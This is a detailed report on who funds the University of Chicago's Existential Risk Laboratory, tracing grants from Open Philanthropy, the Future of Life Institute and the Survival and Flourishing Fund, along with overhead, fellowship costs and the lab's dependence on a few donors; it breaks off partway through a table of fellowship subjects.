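# Who funds the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab)

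## What is XLab, and how does outside money reach it?

The Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab) is a research and teaching initiative at the University of Chicago. It focuses on existential risks, which are threats such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics, climate change and advanced AI that could cause human extinction or do permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. The limited public records of its funding suggest that a few grantmakers worried about these dangers helped start the lab and have largely kept it going. The biggest is Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. It recommended four rounds of grants for XLab between 2022 and 2025. These total about $1.17 million, based on amounts published by Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation that most often pays the grants it recommends. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit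 concerned with extreme risks from technology, listed another $380,000 in *The University of Chicago* (2023). XLab may also have received money that nobody has listed.

### The lab

Daniel Holz, the astrophysicist who founded XLab, also chairs the board of experts that sets the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of how close civilisation is to ending itself. The Clock belongs to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which is housed in the university's public policy school. Holz told the podcaster Liron Shapira in early 2026 that the Bulletin nevertheless has no formal connection with the university and does no research of its own. Students kept coming to him wanting to work on threats to civilisation, and he had "nothing to offer them". XLab was meant to fill that gap. Because the Bulletin is separate, a donation to it is not a donation to XLab.

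The lab grew partly out of a course, "Are We Doomed? Confronting the End of the World," which Holz and the sociologist James Evans taught online to more than 75 undergraduates in spring 2021. University of Chicago Magazine's *Are we doomed?* called the course "a sort of proving ground" for a future Existential Risk Laboratory, which was still being planned when the article appeared, apparently in 2023.

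The lab's other origin is a summer fellowship that was already running by then. The Chicago School of Existential Risk (CSXR) advertised a full-time, 12-week research programme on AI and biosecurity on the website of the university's effective altruism group. (Effective altruism, discussed below, is a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good.) Open Philanthropy recommended a first grant for CSXR in June 2022. By the following spring the fellowship carried the lab's name. XLab's *Applications open! UChicago Existential Risk Laboratory’s 2023 Summer Research Fellowship* offered ten weeks on campus and reported that the previous year's fellows thought well of the programme. So the fellowship and its outside funding came before the lab that Holz had in mind was fully formed. It is unclear exactly how the two joined. The page on the student group's website also doesn't establish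 that the group ran CSXR or paid for it.

Funders still describe the fellowship more often than any other XLab activity. In 2023 XLab expected to take 10 to 20 fellows and offered each either $7,000 with university housing and meals or $9,600 without. For 2025 the University of Chicago advertised $7,500 or $9,500 on similar terms. According to Holz in Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026), more than 100 students from across the world have taken part since 2022.

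XLab does more than run a summer fellowship, though Good Ventures' *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program*, the entry for a 2023 grant, describes the lab only as "a summer research fellowship". "Are We Doomed?" continues as an XLab course. Its winter 2024 syllabus, *Are We Doomed?* (Holz and Evans, 2024), lists it under astronomy and sociology course codes, among others, and schedules weekly sessions of nearly three hours, starting with nuclear war. Students also do research during the academic year. Holz's examples in the interview with Shapira include better models of nuclear winter, a map of AI data centres, and attempts to reproduce published AI safety results, some of which have failed. The lab also organises conferences, including a 2025 assembly at which Nobel laureates and nuclear experts drew up recommendations for preventing nuclear war. It hopes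 eventually to offer a degree programme.

XLab is part of the Physical Sciences Division, under the Enrico Fermi Institute, according to an undated University of Chicago advertisement for a project associate, a junior post that supports the fellowship, student research and events. The advertisement is one of the few public documents that explicitly show the lab's dependence on grants. XLab's grants fund the post, which the university expects to continue "as long as funding allows". The pay was $33 to $40 an hour for a 37.5-hour week, or about $64,000 to $78,000 over a full year. With benefits at the 25.4% rate that the university set for staff on non-federal money from July 2025, the post would cost roughly $81,000 to $98,000 a year, equal to around a third of the $285,000 grant that Open Philanthropy recommended in 2023.

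### Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures and effective altruism

Open Philanthropy began as a joint project of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. Open Philanthropy became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that she and Moskovitz chose not to hire their own foundation staff because they wanted the research and grant recommendations to be available to other donors as well.

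That history explains why Open Philanthropy "recommends" grants, which some other body usually pays. In 2025 Open Philanthropy's *Governance* named the Good Ventures Foundation as the most common payer. Others included donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors suggest where the money should go, and two affiliated nonprofits. Good Ventures had no employees and relied on Open Philanthropy's staff.

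The adviser and the foundation are closely linked, though. Most of the staff who investigate and recommend grants work for a company whose board includes Tuna, as chair, and Moskovitz. The couple also covered Open Philanthropy's operating costs. A recommendation is therefore probably very close to a decision, even if someone else is the legal donor. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* describes much the same arrangement today, and its *Who We Are* uses the phrase "outsourced foundation staff" for the organization's work on behalf of Good Ventures.

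Coefficient Giving (2025) announced its new name on 18 November 2025 and said that its mission had not changed. The organisation wanted to bring in more donors. It had directed over $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and more than double that in 2025 by the time of the announcement. All four rounds of XLab grants came before the name change.

Both names belong to an organisation with close ties to effective altruism. *Effective altruism in depth*, an introduction on the movement's main website, describes it as a research field and a practical movement in which people try to identify the world's most pressing problems and the best solutions to them, then act on what they find. GiveWell describes it as trying to do "as much good as possible with each dollar and each hour". Many people in the movement prioritise existential risk because they think the stakes are enormous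 and few others fund the work.

Open Philanthropy chose its causes in much this way, by asking how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little money it already attracts, and how much additional money would help. It also supported the effective altruism (EA) movement directly. Good Ventures lists the 2023 XLab grant under "growing and empowering the EA community". On the day Open Philanthropy changed its name, a staff member wrote on the movement's online forum, in *Big news from Open Philanthropy Coefficient Giving today*, that its relationship with effective altruism would not change and that it would keep funding groups that help the community to grow. It had divided its capacity-building programme, which pays to bring people into a field and train them, between two new funds, but the team and its tasks did not change.

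### From application to account

Good Ventures' entry for XLab's 2025 grant, *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)*, traces it to a public request for work that builds capacity to deal with risks from transformative AI. The entries for 2022 and 2023 mention no such request, so those grants may have started less formally.

However the process starts, a professor applies for such money partly through the university, which asks its researchers to route funding proposals internally, with a budget and any request for an exception to its overhead rules. The director of University Research Administration, a central office, is the official who can act for the institution. The grantmaker's staff investigate the proposal and, if they like it, recommend a sum, which Good Ventures or another body then pays.

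Grants for XLab go to the University of Chicago. The university's *Quick Reference Fact Sheet* tells foundations to make cheques out to "The University of Chicago" and send them to the research administration office. Accordingly, Good Ventures names the university as the recipient of the XLab grants. The grants appear in Good Ventures' portfolio, which is good evidence that Good Ventures paid them, though the entries don't name the payer, only the body that recommended the grants.

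The grant's stated purpose ties the money to Holz's lab. Good Ventures gives the purpose as "To support the Existential Risk Laboratory", which would rule out spending the grant on a telescope but doesn't specify whether XLab could use it for a conference or a researcher's winter salary. The longer descriptions mention only the summer fellowship. The grant agreement would show which uses are allowed, but it is not public. A financial administrator at XLab tracks day-to-day spending against the budget, with help from the project associate.

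Money can also reach XLab by another route. The 2025 support came as two grants, one to the university and one to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that handles spending and administration for university research groups.

Before the lab spends a grant, the university may take a share for overhead, also called indirect costs, which covers buildings, utilities, libraries, and administrative offices. For research on campus, the federal government pays the university an additional 64% of most direct costs. Foundations pay far less. Under the university's rules, a nonprofit funder pays its published overhead rate, or 20% of total direct costs if it has no published rate. Any other rate requires a waiver.

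Open Philanthropy's *Policy on Indirect Costs* capped overhead for universities at 10% of direct costs, and Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* keeps the cap. Because the percentage applies to direct costs, a $110 grant can include at most $10 of overhead. On the $285,000 grant of 2023, overhead would have been about $26,000 at the 10% cap, leaving $259,000 for the lab, and $47,500 at the university's default rate of 20%.

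The amount the university charges depends on which costs it counts as well as on the rate. It leaves scholarships and fellowships out of the calculation for federal grants, but leaves out nothing for foundation grants. Stipends are a large part of the cost of a summer fellowship. Twenty fellows on the higher 2023 stipend would have received $192,000 in total. Together, the two sets of rules make a charge of up to 10% most likely for XLab's Open Philanthropy money, but nobody has published the rate the university applied, and it could have been lower.

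### What a grant database can and cannot tell

Nearly all of the dollar figures for XLab's funding come from the funders' own listings. Good Ventures publishes a database, which anyone can download, that lists each grant's title, recipient, topic, award date and amount. A separate page may add a sentence or two about the grant's purpose. Many private donors disclose less than this, and the listings are enough to establish who supported XLab and roughly how much they gave.

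The database entries are not enough to reconstruct the lab's accounts. They contain no budgets, so they do not show how much went to stipends, staff or housing. They give the month of each award but not the payment dates, which matter when a grant runs across several academic years. The first grant, in 2022, covered 18 months. The entries also omit conditions, reporting requirements, and any requests that the funder rejected or only partly funded. FLI's page lists an "amount recommended", which does not necessarily mean that the university received that sum.

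Coefficient Giving says in *Our Process for Publishing Grants* that it lists the "vast majority" of its grants, usually within a few months, and that it sometimes waits for the recipient to announce a grant first. In rare cases it leaves a grant out for reasons of safety, privacy or effectiveness. Some entries combine several similar grants, which makes it easy to count the same money twice or to credit one recipient with another's share. The organisation stopped writing summary pages for most grants in mid-2025, just after the latest of the four rounds. Any later grant to XLab may therefore be listed with less explanation than the earlier ones, or not be listed yet.

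## What has Open Philanthropy given, and for what?

Open Philanthropy recommended four grants totaling $1,038,528 to the University of Chicago for XLab between June 2022 and May 2025. Another grant in 2025 went to BERI on the lab's behalf and probably brings the total to $1,174,600.

| Award date | Amount to the university | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $207,000 | The Chicago School of Existential Risk (CSXR), a student fellowship for research on reducing existential risks, over 18 months |
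| May 2023 | $285,000 | XLab, described as a summer fellowship for students focused on reducing existential risks |
| April or June 2024 | $301,800 | XLab, in almost the same words as in 2023 |
| May 2025 | $244,728 | XLab, described as a summer fellowship for independent student projects on AI and other existential risks |
| Total | $1,038,528 | |

The month of the 2024 award is uncertain. One listing dates it to April, but Good Ventures refers to "June 2024 support" in its entry for the following year's grant. The date doesn't affect the total and matters mainly for working out which summer each grant paid for.

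The grants are hard to match to particular years. Open Philanthropy gave the first grant a term of 18 months. Counted from June 2022, that runs to about the end of 2023 and covers two summers. Yet Open Philanthropy recommended another $285,000 in May 2023, when the first grant had more than half a year left. The programme may have grown, or some of the new money may have been for 2024. The later entries list no term.

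### The 2025 grants and BERI

The university's grant fell by 19% in 2025, which looks like a funder losing interest. It probably wasn't. According to Good Ventures, the award was one of a pair totalling $380,800, and the other grant went to BERI. Subtracting the university's $244,728 leaves $136,072 for BERI. Together the two grants were 26% larger than the 2024 award. (The $380,800 is separate from the $380,000 that FLI listed for XLab in 2023, despite the resemblance.)

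The $136,072 figure for BERI is inferred, and is correct only if the combined total is current. Good Ventures notes that the grant amount changed in August 2025, but doesn't give the earlier figure or say which number changed. The university's share seems to have stayed the same, because Open Philanthropy's grants database already listed it as $244,728 on 24 July. The revision may have been to BERI's share or the combined total, or Good Ventures may have been recording a change that Open Philanthropy had already made. A separate entry for the BERI grant would confirm its amount, but there doesn't appear to be one.

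BERI has worked with university research groups since 2017. In a call for new applicants that appears to date from 2023, it said it had provided more than $6 million in support for projects at Berkeley, Oxford, Stanford, MIT and elsewhere. It buys equipment, software and food for the groups it takes on, hires experts to help with their research, and gives them access to an Uber account, all free of charge.

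Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration* (2017) gives the case for paying for this support through BERI rather than the university. It describes a grant of $403,890 for BERI's work with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at UC Berkeley. Open Philanthropy's impression was that academic institutions often find it difficult "to flexibly spend funds on technical, administrative, and other support services". BERI had already helped the Berkeley centre with its website and events, and might go on to hire engineers, software developers or illustrators for it. Open Philanthropy thought BERI could plausibly do the same for other universities, and later recommended $70,000 for BERI to take on more university groups in 2024.

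BERI can also handle the main costs of a summer fellowship. In March 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended $210,000 for BERI to provide stipends for the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's summer research fellowship, according to the grant description reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. Open Philanthropy (2022) recommended another $400,000 to BERI for the fellowship in June 2022, the same month as the first Chicago grant, which went to the university alone. Open Philanthropy was thus funding two similar student programmes by different routes, and in 2025 it began to use both for XLab.

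It is unclear what BERI was supposed to buy for XLab with the $136,072. Some of Open Philanthropy's other grants to BERI for a single research group were much smaller, between $30,000 and $59,400, so this one may have covered stipends or staff as well as software and lunches. Avoiding university overhead was probably not the main motive, because under Open Philanthropy's 10% cap the university could have taken at most about $12,400.

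### How the stated purpose changed

In 2022 Open Philanthropy filed the CSXR grant under "global catastrophic risks", its general heading for threats that could endanger billions of people. It did not single out AI or mention effective altruism.

Good Ventures' description of the 2023 grant refers to "the EA community", while Open Philanthropy's refers to "the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction". The difference is relevant to anyone citing the grant as evidence of XLab's ties to effective altruism.

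The difference in wording probably has little to do with XLab. Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team was formerly called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)", according to Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building*. (Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-term future should be a leading moral priority.) The same mismatch appears in descriptions of two grants, totalling $286,500, that Open Philanthropy recommended for a summer fellowship at the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative, now Pivotal Research. Good Ventures referred to the EA community, while Open Philanthropy referred to people working on catastrophic risk. Good Ventures may have kept an older label after Open Philanthropy had replaced it. Good Ventures' wording is good evidence that XLab's money came from a programme with roots in building the EA movement, but not that XLab agreed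 to recruit for that movement.

By 2024, the Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures sites used the same category for the $301,800 grant, "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". The team responsible for that category wants more people to work on preventing catastrophes, especially in biosecurity and advanced AI. Open Philanthropy described most of the team's work as finding and supporting people who are, or could become, "helpful partners, critics, and grantees". A ten-week summer research fellowship suits that aim well. Even if it doesn't produce an important paper, it gives students a reason to stay in the field and lets others see how good they are.

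The focus area stayed the same in 2025, but Good Ventures now listed AI first, describing the fellows as working on "AI and other existential risk areas". The public request behind the grant appears to be Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, which was still open in 2026. "Transformative" means AI that changes civilisation at least as much as the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions did. Coefficient Giving wants to fund projects that bring new people into the field, support those already in it, or contribute to discussion of what such AI might do. One of its hypothetical examples is a summer fellowship for people with technical backgrounds to work on a mix of AI research and policy.

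XLab's fellowship was similar to that example but broader. For summer 2025 the University of Chicago invited students to work on AI, natural and engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons, and "risk multipliers" such as climate-induced migration. The 2025 money came through the AI request, although Coefficient Giving has a separate programme for projects on global catastrophic risks in general, which might seem a better fit.

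The rules of the request also suggest why Open Philanthropy kept describing XLab as a summer fellowship, though the lab does more than that. Coefficient Giving is unlikely to use this programme to fund an academic lab's research in general, but it may pay for training, mentoring or events that a lab hosts. It concedes that the distinction can be unclear. The programme can fund a fellowship, but it might not cover a researcher's salary for modelling nuclear winter.

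Habit may also be part of the explanation. CSXR was a fellowship programme, and Open Philanthropy treated XLab as the same thing under a new name, adding "formerly known as the Chicago School of Existential Risk" to every later description. In July 2023, two months after Open Philanthropy's second award, the Future of Life Institute listed XLab's postdoctoral fellowship and undergraduate courses alongside its summer programme. Open Philanthropy's descriptions are therefore a reasonable guide to what it most wanted to fund, but not to what XLab was doing at the time.

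### What a summer costs

XLab planned for 15 to 20 fellows in summer 2026 and offered each of them $10,000. Stipends alone would therefore cost $150,000 to $200,000, or 39% to 53% of the two 2025 grants combined.

Fellows on technical projects could also receive $4,000 each for processing power and paid access to AI models. The number of technical fellows isn't known, but if all 20 places went to them, this would add $80,000 and bring the total to $280,000. That total excludes the other benefits XLab promised: dormitory rooms, a full dining hall plan, weekday lunches, shared office space, workshops and regular meetings with a research manager.

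Staff costs would raise the figure further, though only part of the project associate's job concerns the fellowship. Twenty technical fellows and a full year of the associate's time, at up to $98,000 with benefits, would cost up to $378,000 before housing and meals. That is almost the total of the two 2025 grants, but the match is a coincidence and shouldn't be read as the lab's budget. It does suggest that funding of this size would cover one well-equipped summer and little else.

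The 2025 fellowship was cheaper to run. Stipends that year were $7,500 or $9,500, depending on whether a fellow lived on campus, so a group of 15 to 20 would have received between $112,500 and $190,000 in total. The stipend for fellows in university housing rose by a third from 2025 to 2026.

Open Philanthropy was paying similar or much larger sums for other summer programmes at the time. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Global Catastrophic Risks"* includes $350,000 for the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative's 2025 summer fellowship and $1,686,290 for an AI safety summer fellowship run by PIBBSS, another research and training group. Open Philanthropy also listed $165,000 for a summer programme on transformative AI at Stanford. These figures show that XLab's support was not unusually generous, but they can't be used to compare cost per student because the listings omit the number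 of places.

The two XLab grants together would also be about a thousandth of what Coefficient Giving donated to AI safety in 2025. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running comparison of grantmakers, puts that total at about $400 million across 226 grants.

### The missing 2026 award

The funder of the 2026 fellowship is not publicly known. No 2026 award from Coefficient Giving to XLab appears to be public. The lab could have applied again, since Coefficient Giving was still accepting applications under its AI request and expected to make most decisions within three months. Coefficient Giving could also have made an award it hasn't yet listed.

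Alternatively, the 2025 grants may have paid for some of the 2026 programme. The University of Chicago set a deadline of 9 March for summer 2025 applications, about two months before the month of the award, so XLab had advertised stipends and housing before the grant's official date. It may have had an informal assurance from Open Philanthropy, or enough money left from earlier grants to cover the summer. If earlier grants covered the summer, some of the 2025 money could have been left for the following year. A different donor may also have paid for all or part of the 2026 programme.

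## Who else has paid for XLab?

Apart from Open Philanthropy's grants, XLab has two publicly recorded awards: $380,000 in 2023, very probably all from FLI, and $329,000 in 2026, nearly all from Dustin Moskovitz. Both came through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which collects and evaluates grant applications for a few donors. The university hosts the lab and provides some of its professors' time, but there is no public sign that it also gives cash.

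### One grant of $380,000 or two?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists the $380,000 as general support for XLab, and FLI listed the same amount on its website that July. These are probably the same grant, which SFF's process recommended and FLI paid, so adding them to get $760,000 would probably count it twice.

SFF calls itself a "virtual fund" because it mostly helps donors decide where to give rather than giving away its own money. It began in 2019 with about $2 million from BERI, which had received the money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The first round of 2023 had two donors, Tallinn and FLI, and six assessors, whom SFF calls Recommenders.

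Each Recommender estimated how much good each additional dollar would do for each applicant. For example, a Recommender might value a lab's first $200,000 highly because it would pay for a fellowship, but value the next $200,000 much less. A computer then simulated the Recommenders taking turns allocating money, each time to whatever that Recommender valued most. The Recommenders discussed the results and revised their estimates. Tallinn and FLI also estimated how far to defer to each Recommender, and could adjust the amounts at the end.

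SFF designed this process to favour applicants that at least one Recommender is excited about, so XLab could have received its award without the whole panel rating it highly. No Recommender publicly opposed XLab.

Because Tallinn and FLI funded the round together, SFF's figure for each recipient should equal what the two gave in total. The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) lists FLI's grants, so readers can check this. The other recipients below all work on AI.

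| Recipient | SFF's figure | FLI's figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLab | $380,000 | $380,000 | None |
| Center for AI Safety | $22,000 | $22,000 | None |
| Ought | $358,000 | $358,000 | None |
| FAR AI (general support) | $2,028,000 | $1,858,000 | $170,000, the amount of an advance |
| BERI, for the Center for Human-Compatible AI | $631,000 | $481,000 | $150,000, the amount of an advance |
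| Alignment Research Center, evaluations team | $3,247,000 | $1,401,000 | $1,846,000, the amount of Tallinn's gift |

The Alignment Research Center is the best test because both donors, Tallinn and FLI, supported it. *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview* (jaan, 2024) reports on his giving, and a reader's comment on it lists his ten largest gifts. His $1,846,000 for the centre and FLI's $1,401,000 add up to exactly the amount SFF recommended. Four more of the ten gifts each equal SFF's full recommendation for the recipient, and FLI lists no grants to those four recipients.

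For FAR AI and BERI, the gap equals a "Speculation Grant", an advance that SFF deducts from the final award. XLab had no advance in that round, and FLI's $380,000 covers the whole recommendation, so there was nothing left for Tallinn to pay.

The amounts differ for one recipient, the AI Objectives Institute. FLI listed $500,000 but SFF recommended only $492,000, so at least some of FLI's money must have come from outside the round. FLI could also have made a separate grant to XLab, but it would be quite a coincidence for that grant to match SFF's recommendation to the dollar.

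The main evidence for a second grant is SFF's running list of grants, which names Tallinn as the source of XLab's $380,000. But the list names him for every grant in that round, including the one to the Alignment Research Center, to which FLI gave $1.4 million. It also credits him with FAR AI's $2,028,000, which would have been his second-largest gift of the year but isn't listed among his ten largest. The list is therefore poor evidence of who paid, and any database that copied it would contain the same error.

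SFF did list the two donors' contributions separately in its next round. For example, it credited FLI with $162,000 and Tallinn with $179,000 for AI Impacts, a forecasting group. FLI's annual report gives the same $162,000. The figures for the three other recipients that both donors funded in that round also match.

This evidence doesn't completely rule out a separate gift from Tallinn, since $380,000 would have been too small for the top ten. FLI's tax filings might help, but ProPublica's summary of them, *Future Of Life Institute*, gives total spending and not individual grants. A single grant from FLI is still much more likely, so any total of XLab's funding should include the $380,000 only once.

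The Future of Life Institute (FLI) probably did pay the grant. Its *2023 Grants* lists XLab among the grants FLI "awarded", with the status "Funds allocated", although SFF had warned that some recommended grants might fall through for logistical reasons. Physics Today named FLI as one of XLab's funders in June 2026, but that may refer to the 2023 grant, since no later FLI grant appears to be public.

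Much of FLI's money came from Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who made a large, unconditional donation in 2021. FLI raised little in 2023 and, according to its annual report, used its endowment to cover the rest of its $16.3 million in spending. XLab's grant was just under 4% of the $9.9 million FLI spent on grants. Tallinn sits on FLI's board, so he may have had some influence even if he paid nothing.

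### What FLI hoped the lab would become

SFF recommended "general support", while the Future of Life Institute (FLI) named particular activities, including a postdoctoral fellowship. These descriptions are compatible, because FLI said it was supporting XLab and then explained what the lab was doing "at this stage", which doesn't obviously limit the money to those activities. The grant may therefore have been more flexible than Open Philanthropy's.

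FLI also looked further ahead. It said that XLab's activities were ultimately meant to lead to a minor in Existential Risk Studies, offered through a body with active faculty research groups. (A minor is a secondary subject that an American undergraduate takes alongside a main one.)

Physics Today reported three years later that a degree programme was still only a plan. The article mentions one undergraduate class but neither a minor nor the postdoctoral fellowship, so it is unclear whether XLab ever filled the fellowship, or for how long. Holz's stated ambition had, if anything, grown. He wanted to create "a new discipline" that deals with existential threats as a whole.

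The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Tallinn co-founded in 2012, started a one-year master's degree in 2025 with about 30 students and plans to admit its first PhD students in 2027. It is further along than XLab, but it is also several years older and took 13 years to launch a degree.

XLab's slower progress is weak evidence of whether it used FLI's money well. A minor needs professors who will teach it year after year and a university willing to approve it, and a single grant of $380,000 can't guarantee either. There are some signs that XLab is moving towards the research groups FLI had in mind. In its advertisement for a project associate, the University of Chicago refers to XLab's "growing portfolio of research programs" and its work on developing courses.

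### The 2026 award

SFF lists nothing for XLab in 2024 or 2025. In its 2026 round, SFF recommended $329,000 for general support of the lab, with $19,000 from Tallinn and $310,000 from Moskovitz. BERI is the receiving charity, whereas in 2023 the money was to go directly to the university. Andrew Critch, who co-founded BERI and is its volunteer president, also helped set up SFF.

Moskovitz provided 94% of the total. SFF was a new route for his support of XLab, but he wasn't really a new donor, since Good Ventures is his and Cari Tuna's foundation. SFF names him personally, not Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving, so it would be wrong to record the $310,000 as a Coefficient Giving grant.

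XLab may not have expected Moskovitz's money when it applied, since SFF's call for applications named Tallinn as the round's funder and didn't mention Moskovitz. SFF later expected to distribute $63.64 million in the main round, up from its earlier estimate of $14 million to $28 million. Moskovitz's participation probably explains much of the increase.

Tallinn's share for XLab was small. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, which also runs a summer fellowship, received $340,000 from Tallinn and $156,000 from Moskovitz in the same round. If FLI paid the whole 2023 grant, Tallinn's only confirmed contribution to XLab through SFF is the $19,000. It would be misleading to call him one of the lab's main backers.

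The award probably came too late to explain how XLab could offer places for summer 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expected to announce its main recommendations in September, after the summer programme, according to its *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. XLab could have received some money sooner through a Speculation Grant, because SFF guarantees consideration only to applicants that have already won one. But SFF doesn't show an advance for XLab, and the award seems more likely to support work after that summer.

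It is also unclear whether the $310,000 added to or replaced a Coefficient Giving grant. If it replaced one, XLab's support fell, because the whole SFF award was about 14% smaller than Open Philanthropy's two 2025 grants combined.

### What the university contributes

The University of Chicago's most visible contribution is hosting the lab and its course. Holz and Evans are professors there, so the university presumably pays for their teaching through their normal salaries. Their time may well be the university's largest contribution, but nobody has published an estimate of its value.

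Space is harder to classify. The university may provide the fellows' shared offices free, charge the lab for them or cover them through overhead.

XLab may use grant money to buy the fellows' dormitory rooms and meals from the university, in which case they aren't a university contribution. In 2023, fellows who did without housing and meals received stipends $2,600 higher than those who took them. At that rate, room and board for 10 to 20 fellows would be worth roughly $26,000 to $52,000.

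The clearest evidence about cash is the project associate's job, which is grant-funded and, according to the University of Chicago, includes researching funding opportunities and helping with grant proposals. The lab is thus using grant money partly to look for more grants. This would make sense for a small staff even if the university also contributed, but it suggests that XLab can't count on a university budget to keep the post going.

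The university may have kept some of FLI's grant as overhead. At its default rate of 20%, it would have kept about $63,000 and left about $317,000 for the lab's direct costs, but the actual rate isn't public. Outside funders' grants for XLab are not university support, even when they are paid to the university.

No internal university grant to XLab appears to be public, but a department could have paid for a speaker, a room or a few months of a student's time without announcing it.

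### Conferences, other programmes and private donors

XLab's best-known event, the 2025 assembly of Nobel laureates and nuclear experts, also has no publicly identified funder. Physics Today credits the lab with organising it but doesn't say who paid. Flights, hotels and a venue could easily have cost a lot, so this is a significant gap in the record.

FLI could plausibly have funded the event. Its 2023 grant was for general support, and in the same year it committed millions of dollars to research on the effects of nuclear war. But XLab would have had to keep some of the grant for two years, and there is no evidence that it used the money this way. The 2026 SFF award came after the event. Open Philanthropy described its grants as support for the summer fellowship, so they are a less likely source, though their terms may have allowed it.

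The Second Look fellowship, another programme connected with XLab, has no published funder or budget either. The same is true of XLab's undergraduate AI safety group, which hosts speakers and runs its own fellowship for students learning about AI governance, security and safety research. A student group may need little more than a room and some food, so it can cost much less than a fellowship that pays stipends.

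Tallinn and Moskovitz are the only individuals a funder has publicly named as donors to XLab. Buterin's money probably reached the lab through FLI, but FLI chose the recipient, and nothing suggests Buterin had XLab in mind. No named gift to the lab from a Chicago graduate or other private donor appears to be public. A donor could have given money to the university for XLab's use without an announcement, as smaller donors often prefer.

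## What does reliance on these funders mean for the lab?

Most of XLab's recorded money appears to come from the fortune of one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, so the lab could be in trouble if they lost interest. There is much less evidence that the money has changed what the lab studies. The summer fellowship narrowed to AI and nuclear security in 2026, the year after Open Philanthropy made a grant through a programme about AI, but other explanations are at least as plausible.

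### How concentrated is the money?

If FLI's $380,000 is a single grant, XLab has $1,883,600 in recorded funding, including the 2026 award.

| Source | Recorded amount | Share (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, including BERI's implied share | $1,174,600 | 62% |
| FLI | $380,000 | 20% |
| Moskovitz, through SFF | $310,000 | 16% |
| Tallinn, through SFF | $19,000 | 1% |

Before the 2026 award, Open Philanthropy accounted for about 76% of the lab's $1,554,600 in recorded funding. Its share has since fallen to 62%, but the lab's funding is not much more diversified, because nearly all of the new money came from Moskovitz. His gift and Open Philanthropy's grants together make up 79% of the recorded total, slightly more than Open Philanthropy's share before the award.

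If the $380,000 was really two grants, the total would be $2,263,600. Open Philanthropy's share would then be 52%, and the share linked to Moskovitz 66%. (Without the 2026 award, Open Philanthropy's share would be 61%.)

These are shares of recorded funding, not of the lab's budget, and the mix varies a lot by year. Open Philanthropy was the only recorded funder in 2022, 2024 and 2025, but FLI gave more in 2023.

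### How close are the donors to effective altruism?

Open Philanthropy has the clearest ties to effective altruism, since it has funded the movement directly. Its staff didn't recommend Moskovitz's personal gift, but he has done so much of his giving through them that it would be odd to treat him as an outsider to the movement.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says in its *Frequently asked questions* that it is not a longtermist or effective altruist organisation, and that its endowment guarantees its independence. Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* describes Open Philanthropy, FLI and SFF as having "strong connections" to the movement, and FLI has received about $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy. Both descriptions can be true, because an organisation can take a movement's money and share its worries without belonging to it.

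Tallinn is also hard to classify. Some of SFF's grants have gone to building the EA community, but he co-founded Cambridge's existential risk centre with an astrophysicist and a philosopher, and effective altruists are not the only people who worry about extinction.

"EA-funded" fairly describes between 62% and 79% of XLab's recorded money, depending on how one counts Moskovitz's gift. It would be safer to say that all the recorded money comes from donors worried about existential risk, most of them close to effective altruism.

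### How fragile is the funding?

XLab has depended on a series of fairly small awards, the first of which covered only 18 months. If a funder did not renew its award, the lab might have to cancel the next summer's fellowship or let staff go.

A renewal could fail for reasons unrelated to XLab. Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by half in the early 2020s, then recovered half of the loss. The FTX Future Fund, another large funder of work on catastrophic risks, collapsed in 2022. Good Ventures has also dropped a handful of causes that made up less than 5% of its annual giving, though grants that small to the donor can be almost all the funding for the people working on a cause. Open Philanthropy apologised to the affected grantees for the surprise.

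XLab's funding has held up fairly well. The lab has had at least one recorded award in every year from 2022 to 2026, and Open Philanthropy's support grew by 84% between the first round and the fourth. Funders don't usually keep increasing their support for a programme they are thinking of leaving, but they have no obligation to pay for the next summer, even if they have renewed before.

Holz and Evans would still be professors at the university if every grant ended, and they could presumably go on teaching "Are We Doomed?" The stipends and the jobs of the research managers and project associate are more at risk. Losing a big funder would probably shrink XLab to something like the course it partly grew out of, at least for a while.

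If a current funder left, one new donor could plausibly cover a summer, since FLI's 2023 grant was about as large as Open Philanthropy's whole 2025 round. But few donors work in this area, and they increasingly want to fund AI. Of roughly $34 million that SFF allocated in 2025, about $29 million went to AI and $2.6 million to biosecurity. Only about $160,000 went to other catastrophic risks, the category that includes nuclear war. XLab's nuclear work might therefore be much harder to fund than its AI work.

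### Did the money change what fellows study?

The fellowship's calls for applications show which subjects XLab wanted each year.

| Summer | Subjects invited |
|---|---|
| 2023 | AI governance, technical AI safety, biosecurity, extreme climate change, nuclear safety, and related policy |
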